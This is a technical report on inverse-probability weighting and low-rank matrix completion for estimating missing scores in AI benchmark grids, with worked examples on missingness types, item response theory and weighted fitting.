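# Inverse-probability weighting in low-rank matrix completion, and whether it can correct incomplete AI benchmark grids

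## The grid of scores, its empty cells, and what unbiased means

Low-rank matrix completion is a family of statistical methods for filling the gaps in a table when a few hidden quantities drive most of its entries. Its best-known application is the recommender system, where rows are users, columns are films or songs, and most of the ratings are missing. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI evaluations, where each row is an AI model and each column is a benchmark (a standard test, such as a set of mathematics or coding problems) or a single question from one. These tables are also mostly empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the entries are filled.

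Scores are missing from benchmark grids for several reasons. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) lists the cost of running large benchmarks, private systems, in-house data and errors in data collection, among others. Developers also choose which results to publish. A method that learns only from the observed scores may therefore predict the missing ones badly. Inverse-probability weighting (IPW), a technique from survey sampling and causal inference, is meant to correct this by multiplying each observed score's contribution by one over the probability of observing it. Whether that helps with benchmark data depends on why the scores are missing and what one wants to estimate.

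### Two hidden numbers per row

This report calls the table the grid and each row-column pair a cell. The mask is a second table of the same shape, with a one wherever the grid holds a score and a zero wherever it doesn't. Because the mask has no gaps, *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) can use it to estimate each cell's observation probability, the chance that the cell holds a score. Much of the literature calls this chance the propensity.

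In a low-rank model, every score follows from a few hidden numbers for its row and equally many for its column. The rank is how many. Take four AI models with two hidden numbers each: A (6, 2), B (4, 6), C (8, 4) and D (2, 2). Give four benchmarks their own pairs: mathematics (10, 0), science (8, 2), coding (4, 8) and agent tasks (2, 10). To get a score, multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add. Model A's science score is 6 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 52. The whole grid comes out like this:

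| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding | Agent tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 | 40 | 32 | 46 |
| B | 40 | 44 | 64 | 68 | 54 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 64 | 56 | 68 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 22 |

Suppose that the benchmark pairs are known and that someone has run model A on science and coding only. Its hidden numbers u and v must satisfy 8u + 2v = 52 and 4u + 8v = 40. The only solution is u = 6 and v = 2, which gives an agent-task score of 2 × 6 + 10 × 2 = 32 without anyone running the test. Real algorithms have to estimate the row and column numbers together from noisy scores, so their results are approximate.

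At this size, the low-rank model needs sixteen hidden numbers to produce sixteen scores. For 100 AI models and 100 benchmarks, though, 400 hidden numbers produce 10,000 scores. A sparse grid can be filled in only because there are fewer hidden numbers than scores. The hidden numbers are not unique, since doubling every AI model's first number and halving every benchmark's first number leaves the grid unchanged.

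### Item response theory

When columns are single questions, a cell holds only "right" or "wrong", and sums of products like those above can stray outside the range of a probability. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from the study of human exams, handles this with a curve. In the version that Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) use in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, each AI model has an ability and each question has a discrimination and an easiness. With their scaling constant set to one,

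x = discrimination × ability + easiness

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The second line is the logistic curve, which converts any number into one between zero and one. If a question has discrimination 2 and easiness −1, a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering it correctly, and a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance. If the discrimination is only 0.5, those chances are 27% and 38%, so the question hardly separates the two models.

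This is a low-rank model. Each row has the pair (ability, 1) and each column has the pair (discrimination, easiness), so the table of x values, before the curve is applied, has rank at most two. To fit the model, Qu and colleagues look for the hidden numbers that maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded answers, which is a sum with one term for each observed cell and none for empty cells.

The same form works for whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) pass slope × (capability − difficulty) through a logistic curve, which is the formula above with easiness equal to minus slope times difficulty. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible cells. One capability number per model fitted the scores fairly well, but the errors showed a pattern. Claude models beat their predicted scores on the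 coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models beat theirs on GeoBench, which involves images. A second ability number per model could account for some of this pattern.

### Three kinds of missingness

The standard vocabulary for empty cells goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Rubin wanted to know when an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps, and his condition was that the data be missing at random (MAR). The data are MAR if, given the observed scores, the probability of the mask that actually occurred is the same whatever the unseen scores are.

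Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability that a score is missing does not depend on any scores, seen or unseen. Rubin did not use this term in his 1976 paper, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), although textbooks often credit it to that paper as well. He wrote of data "observed at random", and data are MCAR when they meet both that condition and MAR. Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that a score is missing depends on the unseen score itself, even given everything observed.

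In the Open LLM Leaderboard data used by Kearns (2026) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, scores are plausibly missing completely at random (MCAR). Of the 4,576 models, 181 lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between incomplete results and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped those models. This is consistent with MCAR but doesn't prove it, because whether a score is missing could still depend on the score itself, which is unobserved.

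In the small grid, science scores would be MAR if a laboratory ran the science benchmark only on models scoring above 30 in mathematics. Model D would have no science score because its mathematics score, which is observed, is too low. Once that mathematics score is given, how well D would do in science has no bearing on whether its science score is missing. Real cases are less clear. The grid behind *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) lacks 47,521 of its 1,106,964 model-by-question entries, partly because some model versions were no longer available. MAR is a fair description if release dates account for which versions disappeared, but not if developers withdrew versions because they did badly on the questions at issue.

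Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if, for example, a developer publishes only those above 50. In the small grid, this rule leaves A's scores in mathematics and science, B's in coding and agent tasks, all four of C's, and none of D's. The eight published scores average 64.5, compared with 47.5 for all sixteen.

A series of coin tosses could have produced exactly the same mask. The kind of missingness is a property of the process, so it can't be determined from the pattern of gaps. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) repeats the standard warning that Rubin's condition is untestable. Rubin's definition concerns only the mask that occurred, while most later authors require the same of every mask that could have occurred. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call the stricter condition "missing always at random". The difference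 matters for bias, because bias depends on masks that could have occurred but didn't.

### What recommender papers mean by MNAR

Recommender-system research borrowed these terms and uses them more loosely. Ma and Chen call entries MNAR when some are more likely to be observed than others, but in their model each entry is observed independently of everything else, with its own fixed probability. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues note in *Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) that many papers on matrix completion call both MAR and MNAR data "MNAR". They use "limited" MNAR for the setting that most of the theory covers, where observation probabilities may depend on hidden traits of the row and column, but every cell's probability is above zero and cells are observed independently of one another.

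*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the loose use of "MNAR" with a toy example. Horror fans give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, romance fans do the opposite, and both groups mostly rate what they like. High ratings are therefore more likely to be observed than low ones. Weighting each observed rating by the inverse of its probability of being observed removes the bias, if that probability is known for every user-film pair. This is why people often say that IPW corrects MNAR data.

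*PUID* (Li, 2026) does not really contradict Schnabel and colleagues, though it seems to. Their result takes the right probabilities as known, while Li's concerns what happens when the available features cannot supply them. Li also begins by calling ratings MNAR, then observes that earlier methods assume observation is independent of the rating, given the recorded features of user and item, which is a version of MAR. If an unrecorded factor, such as a user's salary, affects both observation and rating, the weighted estimate is biased even when the probabilities computed from the recorded features are exactly right. Weights built on the full probability, including salary, would still work, but nobody has them.

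Papers also use these terms loosely in the other direction. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that the plain average over observed entries is unbiased when data are missing at random, which is false in Rubin's sense of the term. The laboratory that screens on mathematics produces MAR data, but its three science scores average 56, while the full column averages 47. For the plain average to be unbiased, a cell's chance of appearing must be unrelated to the quantity being averaged. Qu and colleagues label their simulation MAR, but by the strict definition it is MCAR, because they draw the abilities and question traits without regard to position, even though cells go missing more often toward one corner of the grid. Agarwal and colleagues would not call it MCAR either, since they reserve that term for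 grids where every cell has the same probability of appearing.

Strict MNAR seems to occur in real rating data. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service to rate ten randomly chosen songs, then compared the results with ratings the same users had entered by choice. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. Of the 5,400 users they analysed, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Marlin and colleagues note that the gap between the two sets of ratings does not by itself refute MAR, which could still hold under a richer model of the data. Together, though, the gap and the survey answers seem to make a strong case against MAR.

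### Unbiased for which cells

An estimate is unbiased only with respect to a target average, which is the mean of the true scores over a set of cells fixed in advance, whether or not they have been observed. The choice of cells can determine which model ranks first even when no scores are missing. Over all four benchmarks in the small grid, C leads with 68, ahead of B with 54 and A with 46. Over coding and agent tasks alone, B leads C by 66 to 60. Over mathematics and science, A beats B by 56 to 42. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) makes the same distinction between success on the mix of tasks that happened to be run and success on a stated population of tasks, and warns against treating a ranking on one as a ranking on the other.

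Dropping incomplete columns also changes the target. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, is missing 1.15% of its outputs, and 217 of the 232 gaps belong to two of its eighteen models. Rescoring on only the scenarios that all eighteen had completed moved seven models in the middle of the ranking, each within its published margin of uncertainty. The effect was mild in this nearly full grid, but in one that is three-quarters empty, few or no columns may be complete, and any that are complete are unlikely to resemble the rest.

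Seaman and colleagues define bias as the difference between an estimator's average over repeated samples and the true value. For a grid, the natural way to repeat the sampling is to keep the true scores fixed and redraw the mask. An evaluator who selects tasks with known probabilities, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends, could carry out this redraw, but for a grid scraped from press releases it can only be imagined.

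### Loss, score and ranking

Most unbiasedness theorems in this literature concern the fitting loss, the total error that an algorithm tries to minimise. Schnabel and colleagues show that if each cell's probability of being observed is known and above zero, the weighted loss over the observed cells equals, on average, the loss over the full grid. This holds for any one set of predictions chosen before the mask is drawn. But the algorithm chooses its predictions after the mask is drawn, to minimise the loss for that mask, so the filled-in scores can be biased even though the loss is unbiased for predictions fixed in advance. Similarly, the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is a biased estimate of the standard deviation. Penalties that shrink the hidden numbers toward zero also add bias, as does setting the rank too low.

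Users of a leaderboard care more about the estimated score or average. Under the publish-above-50 rule, the published scores average 68 for C, 66 for B and 56 for A, while the true averages are 68, 54 and 46. B's published average is 12 points too high and A's is 10 too high. Those three models stay in the same order, but C's lead over B shrinks from 14 points to 2.

A biased average can also rank worse predictions above better ones. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on film ratings with 5% of entries revealed, comparing two sets of predictions. The first wrongly predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the second did the same for an equal number of four-star ratings. The true mean errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Because low ratings were rarely among the observed entries, the unweighted averages were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look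 better. Weighting by the known probabilities recovered both true values.

Himmi and colleagues treat ranking as the whole purpose of benchmarking, and their method fills gaps with possible orderings instead of scores. An ordering has no expected value in the usual sense, so it is more useful to measure how often the ranking is correct. Even when the estimated averages are unbiased, the ranking can often be wrong. If two models' true averages are one point apart and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three points, the weaker model ranks higher about 41% of the time.

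## What an unweighted low-rank fit gets right when values are missing at random

The laboratory that screened on mathematics has three science scores averaging 56, but the true column average is 47. Weighting can't correct this because model D had no chance of getting a science score, so no observed score can stand in for it. An unweighted low-rank fit recovers the missing score from D's scores in the other three columns. Those scores determine D's two hidden numbers, which give a science score of 20 and bring the column average back to 47.

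### The observed-cell likelihood

A likelihood is the probability of the data under a model (for continuous scores, the probability density), viewed as a function of the model's unknowns. Write u for a row's hidden numbers, v for a column's, and u·v for the sum of products that gives the expected score. If each score equals u·v plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², then, apart from a term that doesn't involve u or v,

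log-likelihood = −(1 / 2σ²) × sum over observed cells of (score − u·v)²

Maximizing this is ordinary least squares on the cells that hold scores. For single questions, let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the probability of a right answer from the logistic curve. Then

log-likelihood = sum over observed cells of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If p is 0.73, a right answer adds −0.31 to the sum and a wrong one adds −1.31. Both formulas give every observed cell the same weight. Qu and colleagues maximize the second formula by solving a series of easier least-squares problems, each built so that its solution never lowers the likelihood.

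### Why the mask drops out

Leaving out the empty cells looks like a shortcut, since the mask is also data. Rubin's argument shows when the shortcut is harmless. Let f be the density of the scores, which depends on the hidden numbers θ, and let g be the probability of the mask given all the scores, which depends on parameters φ of its own (for the laboratory, the cutoff of 30). Nobody knows the unseen scores, so the full likelihood adds up over every value they could take:

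L(θ, φ) = ∫ f(seen, unseen; θ) × g(mask | seen, unseen; φ) d(unseen)

If the data are MAR, g has the same value whatever the unseen scores are, so it can move outside the integral. Integrating f over the unseen scores then leaves the density of the seen ones:

L(θ, φ) = g(mask | seen; φ) × f(seen; θ)

Suppose also that θ and φ are separate, meaning that knowing one would not restrict the other. Then g does not depend on θ, so the hidden numbers that maximize L are those that maximize f(seen; θ). Statisticians call such a mask ignorable. When the noise is independent from cell to cell, the logarithm of f(seen; θ) is the sum over observed cells given above. Because f(seen; θ) contains no observation probabilities, the analyst needs neither weights nor a model of the mask.

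The plain average of the science column has no such protection, although the data are the same, because it ignores the link between science and the other columns. That link carries the information about D.

Ignorability doesn't make the estimates precise. Each row has its own hidden numbers to estimate, so a row with only three scores will have poor estimates however large the rest of the grid is. The argument also depends on f being the right model.

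### Missingness driven by the hidden numbers

A laboratory might skip the science benchmark for models its staff consider weak, without using any recorded score. If the staff are good judges, whether a score is missing then depends on what it would have been. This is not MAR in Rubin's sense, because the observed scores only partly predict the missing ones.

An unweighted fit can still work. If we treat the hidden numbers as fixed unknowns, with one set per row and per column, the likelihood is again a product of f for the seen scores and g for the mask. The hidden numbers now appear in both, so the parameters are no longer separate. Dropping g loses some information, since an empty cell suggests that the AI model is weak. But it doesn't bias the statistical model for the seen scores, because given the mask, each seen score still equals u·v plus noise that averages zero.

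Agarwal and colleagues based their 2021 framework on this condition, which they called "selection on latent factors". It requires the noise in every cell to average zero given the hidden numbers and the mask. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues keep the condition in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026), a much expanded version of that work, and call it fundamentally untestable. Whether a cell holds a score can depend on the expected score u·v, even by a fixed rule, and on which other cells are observed. It cannot depend on the noise, which for a benchmark is the luck of a particular run. A developer who skips a test because the model is bad at that kind of task satisfies the condition, but one who runs the test and publishes the measured score only if it is above 50 generally violates it.

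Some of the exam literature seems to disagree. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) argues that missingness that depends on ability carries information about ability and so cannot be ignored. The disagreement arises because its model treats abilities as draws from a population and estimates the population's distribution along with the question traits. The likelihood then averages over abilities, and the mask no longer factors out, because people with many gaps come from a different part of the population than people with few.

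The practical difference is largest for rows with few scores. Suppose an analyst assumes that abilities are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each score equals ability plus noise of variance 4. The best estimate from n scores is then their average times n / (n + 4). For a model whose true ability is −2, this estimate averages −1 with four scores and −1.92 with a hundred. If weak models tend to have few scores, an analyst who ignores the mask will systematically overrate them. Estimating each ability without an assumed population avoids this bias but gives noisier estimates.

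### Overlap between rows and columns

None of this helps unless the observed cells contain enough information to pin down the missing one. The method of Agarwal and colleagues, synthetic nearest neighbors, makes the requirement easy to see. To fill D's science cell, take two models that do have science scores, A and B, and two benchmarks on which all three models have scores, mathematics and coding. Then look for multiples a and b of A's and B's scores that reproduce D's:

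mathematics: 60a + 40b = 20

coding: 40a + 64b = 24

The solution is a = 1/7 and b = 2/7. Applying the same multiples to the science scores gives 52/7 + 88/7 = 20, which is correct. The calculation doesn't use D's chance of having a science score, which is zero here.

A and B are the anchor rows, and mathematics and coding are the anchor columns. When scores are noisy, the method needs many more anchor rows and columns. It first reduces the complete block where they cross to its main low-rank components, which removes much of the noise, and then finds the multiples by regression. Its advantage over ordinary nearest-neighbor methods is that no anchor row has to resemble D.

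The calculation requires D's hidden pair to be a combination of the anchor rows' pairs, and the science pair to be a combination of the anchor columns' pairs. If D had been tested only on mathematics, its first hidden number would be 2 but its second could be anything, so its science score would be 16 plus twice that unknown number. Nobody can check these conditions directly, because the hidden numbers are unobserved, but a poor fit on the anchor columns is a warning sign.

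A whole grid can also lack overlap. Suppose A and B have only mathematics and science scores, while C and D have only coding and agent-task scores. If we double the first hidden number of A and B and halve that of mathematics and science, the fitted values for all observed scores stay the same, but A's predicted coding score changes from 40 to 64. We can't tell from the observed scores which prediction is right, and reweighting them wouldn't change that.

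Even with good overlap, this generality makes the error bound shrink more slowly as scores are added. When the rank is fixed and there are about as many anchor rows as anchor columns, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues falls roughly as the inverse fourth root of their number, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many of each. In their example of a grid where every missing cell can use the same anchor block, halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many scores in total, compared with four times as many in standard results for uniformly random gaps. These are upper bounds, and Agarwal and colleagues expect that sharper analysis could improve them.

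Their simulations favor synthetic nearest neighbors, but they used easy, noise-free grids, so the mask could not have depended on noise. When 35% of entries were revealed uniformly at random, both synthetic nearest neighbors and a version of the standard algorithm softImpute did well. When entries' chances of appearing depended on their values, synthetic nearest neighbors remained accurate, while softImpute did considerably worse despite a standard correction for uneven observation probabilities. When some entries had no chance of appearing, synthetic nearest neighbors still had the lowest average error, though its results varied more between trials.

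Benchmark data may not contain large enough complete blocks. Luo and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Matrix Completion under Multiple Treatments via Mixed Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, note that the original method needs enough data at each treatment level, which studies with many treatments often lack. Their extension pools information across levels. In a benchmark grid, the nearest equivalent to treatment levels is probably one test run under several settings, such as with and without tools. A few benchmarks that almost every developer reports would help more, since they could serve as anchor columns for nearly every row.

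### A low-rank model that is only approximately right

Rubin's argument justifies the unweighted fit only if the model for the scores is correct. Suppose that a laboratory runs the agent-task benchmark only on models scoring at least 50 in mathematics. In the small grid, only A (32) and C (56) then have agent-task scores, and the data are MAR. An analyst who assumes that a single capability determines both scores predicts each agent-task score as a fixed multiple of the mathematics score. Least squares on A and C gives a multiple of 0.64, so the predictions are 25.6 for B and 12.8 for D, whose true scores are 68 and 24. The filled-in column averages 31.6, while the true average is 45.

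Changing the model to use two hidden numbers fixes the problem, even with the same mask. A and C then imply that the agent-task score is 1.25 times the coding score minus 0.3 times the mathematics score, which gives exactly the right values for B and D.

Weights can help in the first case, within limits. If the laboratory also tested one in ten of the weaker models, counting each of those scores ten times would move the multiple toward 0.8, the best value for all four models together. At 0.8, the predicted column average would be 40, closer to 45 but still wrong. If a statistical model is too simple, weighting moves it toward its best fit to the whole grid, but that fit may still be poor. This matters for real benchmark grids because Ho and colleagues found patterned errors when they fitted scores with a single capability number.

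When the low-rank model is right, weights usually reduce precision. Suppose two equally noisy measurements of the same quantity come from cells with observation probabilities of 1 and 0.1. Their plain average has half the variance of a single measurement, but inverse-probability weighting counts the second ten times as much as the first, which raises the variance to 83% of a single measurement's. Xiong and Pelger (2019), in *Large Dimensional Latent Factor Modeling with Missing Observations*, find the same trade-off in economic data. Their basic estimator needs no model of the observation probabilities, even when the mask depends on the rows' hidden numbers. A version with inverse-probability weights is generally less efficient but can be more robust when the low-rank model is wrong.

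### Penalties that assume uniform sampling

Most low-rank software maximizes the likelihood minus a penalty on large hidden numbers. The penalty reduces overfitting to noise, but it can make the estimates worse even when the mask is unrelated to the scores. Fan, Li and Liao (2020), in *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning*, simulated grids of 100 rows and 200 columns with two hidden numbers per row. In one design, every cell had a 50% chance of being observed. In the other, each row had its own chance, drawn uniformly between 10% and 100%. The errors below measure how far the estimated row numbers were from the true ones, with 0 being a perfect match.

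| Method | Same chance everywhere | Chance differs by row |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in empty cells, rows scaled up by inverse probability | 0.176 | 0.263 |
| Unweighted loss with penalty | 0.116 | 0.211 |
| Row-weighted loss with penalty | 0.114 | 0.131 |
| Unweighted least squares without penalty | 0.109 | 0.119 |

The last method, which alternates between filling the empty cells with its current predictions and refitting, had the lowest error of the four in both designs without using weights in its final fit. The worst method did use inverse-probability weights, but it first put zeros in the empty cells, which is much cruder than weighting a likelihood. For the middle two methods, adding a penalty to the unweighted loss raised the error only a little when all rows were equally full and a lot when they weren't, and weighting the loss by row removed most of that increase.

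The penalty shrinks the estimates for sparse rows more because those rows have fewer scores to offset it. Suppose a row has one hidden number u and n scores, each equal to u plus noise, and the fit adds a penalty of 5u² to the squared errors. The estimate that minimizes the total is the average score times n / (n + 5). This is 90% of the average for a row with 45 scores, but only half for a row with 5.

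The usual penalty is the trace norm, or nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure the sizes of its separate low-rank components. The trace norm also equals the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared hidden numbers, across all ways of writing the matrix as a product of hidden row and column numbers. A large hidden number therefore adds the same penalty for a row with 5 scores as for a row with 45.

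Srebro and Salakhutdinov proposed a fix in *Collaborative Filtering in a Non-Uniform World* (2010). They showed that the plain trace norm may need on the order of n^(4/3) observed entries to learn a simple n-by-n matrix when sampling is uneven, but only about n when it is uniform. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a tenfold difference for a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns. Their weighted trace norm multiplies each row and column by the square root of its share of the observations before taking the trace norm. The penalty on a row's squared hidden numbers is then proportional to how many scores the row has. In the example above, if the average row has 25 scores, the penalty becomes 5u² × n/25, where n is now the row's number of scores, and both rows keep 83% of their average. The weighted version predicted Netflix ratings clearly better than the plain one.

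The weighted trace norm and inverse-probability weighting both use sampling frequencies, but the weighted trace norm reduces the penalty on sparse rows, while inverse-probability weighting makes the scores in those rows count for more in the loss. The weighted trace norm leaves the loss alone, so every observed score still counts once. It corrects uneven shrinkage, but it can't make the observed cells representative of the missing ones if the model is wrong.

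The repair barely penalizes a row with very few scores, so that row's hidden numbers can fit noise. Foygel and colleagues showed in *Learning with the Weighted Trace-norm under Arbitrary Sampling Distributions* (2011) that the weighting needs a further correction to work for every sampling pattern. *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data* (2021) generalizes the penalty from row and column weights to a whole matrix of weights, and examines whether matching that matrix to the sampling probabilities is the best choice.

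A plain penalty can sometimes work even when sampling is uneven. *Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (Athey, Bayati and colleagues, 2017) uses the unweighted loss with a nuclear-norm penalty and extends the theory to grids in which each row has entries up to some date and none afterwards. Benchmark grids can have a similar shape, since developers stop reporting old tests as new ones replace them.

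### The simulations of Qu and colleagues

Qu and colleagues ran the most direct test of unweighted fits on data resembling AI evaluations. They compared five programs, none of which uses inverse-probability weights, on simulated answers from 1,000 models to 1,000 questions, with 50 replicates per setting. They drew abilities from a standard normal distribution, discriminations from the range 0.5 to 1, and easiness values from a normal distribution centered on zero. They generated the answers from the same one-ability logistic model they fitted, so the simulations can't show what happens when that model is wrong.

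In the MCAR setting, they deleted up to 80% of the answers uniformly at random. Accuracy fell as more answers were deleted. Four of the five programs did about equally well, and py-irt did worse throughout.

The setting labeled MAR gave similar results, as expected, because an answer's chance of being missing depends only on its position in the grid, which is unrelated to ability. When half of all answers are missing, that chance ranges from 27% in one corner to 73% in the opposite one. Numbering the rows by ability would have made a better test, because the mask would then depend on the hidden numbers. In theory, the unweighted fit should still work then, given enough scores per row, but these simulations don't cover that case.

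For the MNAR setting, the simulation picks columns at random and deletes every model's wrong answers in them. The program mirt failed every time. Qu and colleagues report that their method still ordered the parameters well and estimated the x values accurately. The first result shows less than it seems to, and the second is hard to explain.

The columns with no deletions are complete. If the simulation picks half of the columns, the other 500 questions are enough to rank the models by themselves. Even a plain average of all the answers left after deletion would keep the models in order, though it would badly inflate their scores. A model that truly gets a share p of the questions right would appear to get 2p / (1 + p) right, apart from chance variation, so true rates of 40% and 60% would become 57% and 75%.

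In the columns with deletions, only right answers remain. The likelihood for such a column keeps rising as the question's estimated easiness grows, so the easiness has no finite best estimate. Any finite estimate depends on where the algorithm starts and stops, or on an imposed limit. The likelihood therefore can't produce accurate x values in those columns. The lack of wrong answers may also explain why mirt failed, since Qu and colleagues say elsewhere that questions with nearly constant answers can make it break down.

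The ranking stays the same because the deletions follow the same rule for every model, but developers who choose what to publish have no reason to treat every model alike. Suppose only one model, with a true rate of 40%, has its wrong answers deleted in half of the columns. Its apparent rate rises to 57%, which puts it ahead of a model with a true rate of 50% and no deletions. An unweighted low-rank fit would also overrate the first model, because the deletions depend on whether its answers are right.

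## How inverse-probability weights enter the likelihood

Weights could not correct that overrating, because the deleted wrong answers had no chance of appearing. If one in ten of them had survived, the data for the model with a true rate of 40% would contain, out of 1,000 questions, 400 right answers, 300 wrong ones from the columns without deletions and about 30 wrong ones from the columns with deletions. Counting each of those 30 ten times restores the total of 600 wrong answers and the rate of 40%. The analyst needs to know the survival rate but nothing about the deleted answers.

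### From a survey estimator to a weighted loss

The idea comes from survey sampling, where statisticians often question some groups at higher rates than others. Write π for a cell's observation probability and N for the number of cells in the target average, including the empty ones. The estimator that Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952 is

estimated mean = (1/N) × sum over observed cells of score / π

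The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* calls 1/π the design weight, which can be read as the number of cells that an observed cell represents. A cell with π = 0.2 represents itself and four others.

Suppose 200 AI models could take a benchmark. The 100 strong models average 80 points and the 100 weak ones average 40, so the true mean is 60. Each strong model has a 0.8 chance of having a score and each weak model has a 0.2 chance, so we expect 80 scores from strong models and 20 from weak ones. Their plain mean is (80 × 80 + 20 × 40) / 100 = 72. The weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for strong models and 1/0.2 = 5 for weak ones. With these weights, the 80 scores from strong models count as 100 and the 20 from weak models also count as 100, so the weighted mean is 60.

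The same weights work for a fitting loss. Let m be a cell's entry in the mask, which is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so that it averages π over repeated draws. For any predictions fixed in advance,

weighted loss = (1/N) × sum over all cells of (m / π) × loss

average weighted loss = (1/N) × sum over all cells of (π / π) × loss = full-grid loss

The same proof, with "loss" replaced by "score", shows that the Horvitz–Thompson mean is unbiased. Both proofs need every π to be above zero. Schnabel and colleagues point out that the proofs use only each cell's own probability, so the cells don't have to be observed independently. *Statistical Inference for Matching Decisions via Matrix Completion under Dependent Missingness* (2025) uses the same weighted loss for one-to-one matchings, where observing one pair rules out every other pair that shares a member. Benchmark scores are often observed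 together, because a developer runs a whole suite or none of it. This dependence leaves the weighted loss unbiased but usually makes it more variable.

### Two weighted low-rank objectives

For continuous scores, Schnabel and colleagues choose the hidden numbers that minimize

sum over observed cells of (1/π) × (score − u·v)² + λ × (sum of all squared hidden numbers)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their version also has an offset for each row, each column and the whole grid. Ma and Chen weight the errors in the same way but penalize the trace norm of the completed matrix. This makes the problem convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

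For right-or-wrong answers, let p again be the probability of a right answer. The weighted log-likelihood is

sum over observed cells of (1/π) × [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With p = 0.73, a right answer from a cell with π = 0.2 adds about −1.6 to this sum, compared with −0.31 without the weight.

A more general form of this weighting applies when a model is trained on one mix of inputs and used on another. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) weight each log-likelihood term by the ratio of its input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the training data. If the target counts every cell equally, this ratio is proportional to 1/π. If the target covers only coding and agent tasks, scores from the other columns get a weight of zero, so a low-rank fit would lose the mathematics and science scores that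 help determine each row's hidden numbers. It makes more sense to fit the whole grid and then average the coding and agent columns.

An alternating algorithm can minimize the weighted squared error. It starts with a guess at every column's hidden numbers and treats them as known. Each row's hidden numbers then come from a weighted regression:

u = (sum of v vᵀ / π + λI)⁻¹ × (sum of v × score / π)

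Both sums run over the row's observed cells, v vᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the entries of v, and I is the identity matrix. The algorithm then holds the rows fixed and solves the same kind of regression for each column. It repeats the two steps until the objective stops falling. When the cells record right or wrong answers, each step is a weighted logistic regression, which itself takes a few iterations to solve.

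Suppose a model has one hidden number, u, which is fitted without a penalty. The model scored 60 on a benchmark with v = 10 and π = 0.8, and 40 on a benchmark with v = 5 and π = 0.2. The first score alone implies u = 6, and the second implies u = 8. Unweighted least squares gives u = 6.4, because the benchmark with the larger v has more influence. The weighted fit gives u = (750 + 1,000) / (125 + 125) = 7.

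If every cell in a row has the same observation probability π, the weights cancel in that row's regression, except that they change the penalty's relative strength. They still affect the column regressions, where scores from sparse rows get more weight.

This objective isn't convex, so the alternating steps may not reach the best fit. *Recovery guarantee of weighted low-rank approximation via alternating minimization* (Li, Liang and Risteski, 2016) proves that, for suitable matrices and weights, a version of the algorithm gets close to the true low-rank matrix even from a random start. The remaining error depends on the size of the weighted noise, so large weights on noisy cells weaken the guarantee.

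### From an unbiased loss to a fitted score

The small grid of four models shows how far a fit can be biased when its loss is not. Suppose the laboratory always runs the agent-task benchmark on A and C, and tosses a fair coin for each of B and D. Scores for B and D then get a weight of 2. The analyst again assumes a single capability, so that each agent-task score is a fixed multiple of the mathematics score. The weighted least-squares multiple is the sum of weight × mathematics × agent tasks, divided by the sum of weight × mathematics². The coin tosses have four equally likely outcomes:

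| Scores besides A and C | Numerator | Denominator | Fitted multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,400 | 10,000 | 0.640 |
| B | 11,840 | 13,200 | 0.897 |
| D | 7,360 | 10,800 | 0.681 |
| B and D | 12,800 | 14,000 | 0.914 |
| Average | 9,600 | 12,000 | 0.783 |

With all four scores and no weights, the numerator would be 9,600 and the denominator 12,000, so the weighted numerator and denominator are both unbiased. The full-grid multiple is 9,600/12,000 = 0.8. But the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, and the fitted multiple averages 0.783. The predicted column mean therefore averages 39.2, compared with 40 for the full data.

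The gap between the weighted loss and the full-grid loss shrinks as a grid grows, under certain conditions. It has to shrink for all candidate predictions at once, because the algorithm searches among them for one with a low weighted loss. Schnabel and colleagues proved a bound on this gap for a finite set of candidates and independently observed cells. The bound loosens as the number of candidates grows and as the observation probabilities shrink. Ma and Chen's large-grid result requires bounded scores, probabilities that stay above a fixed floor, and growing numbers of both rows and columns.

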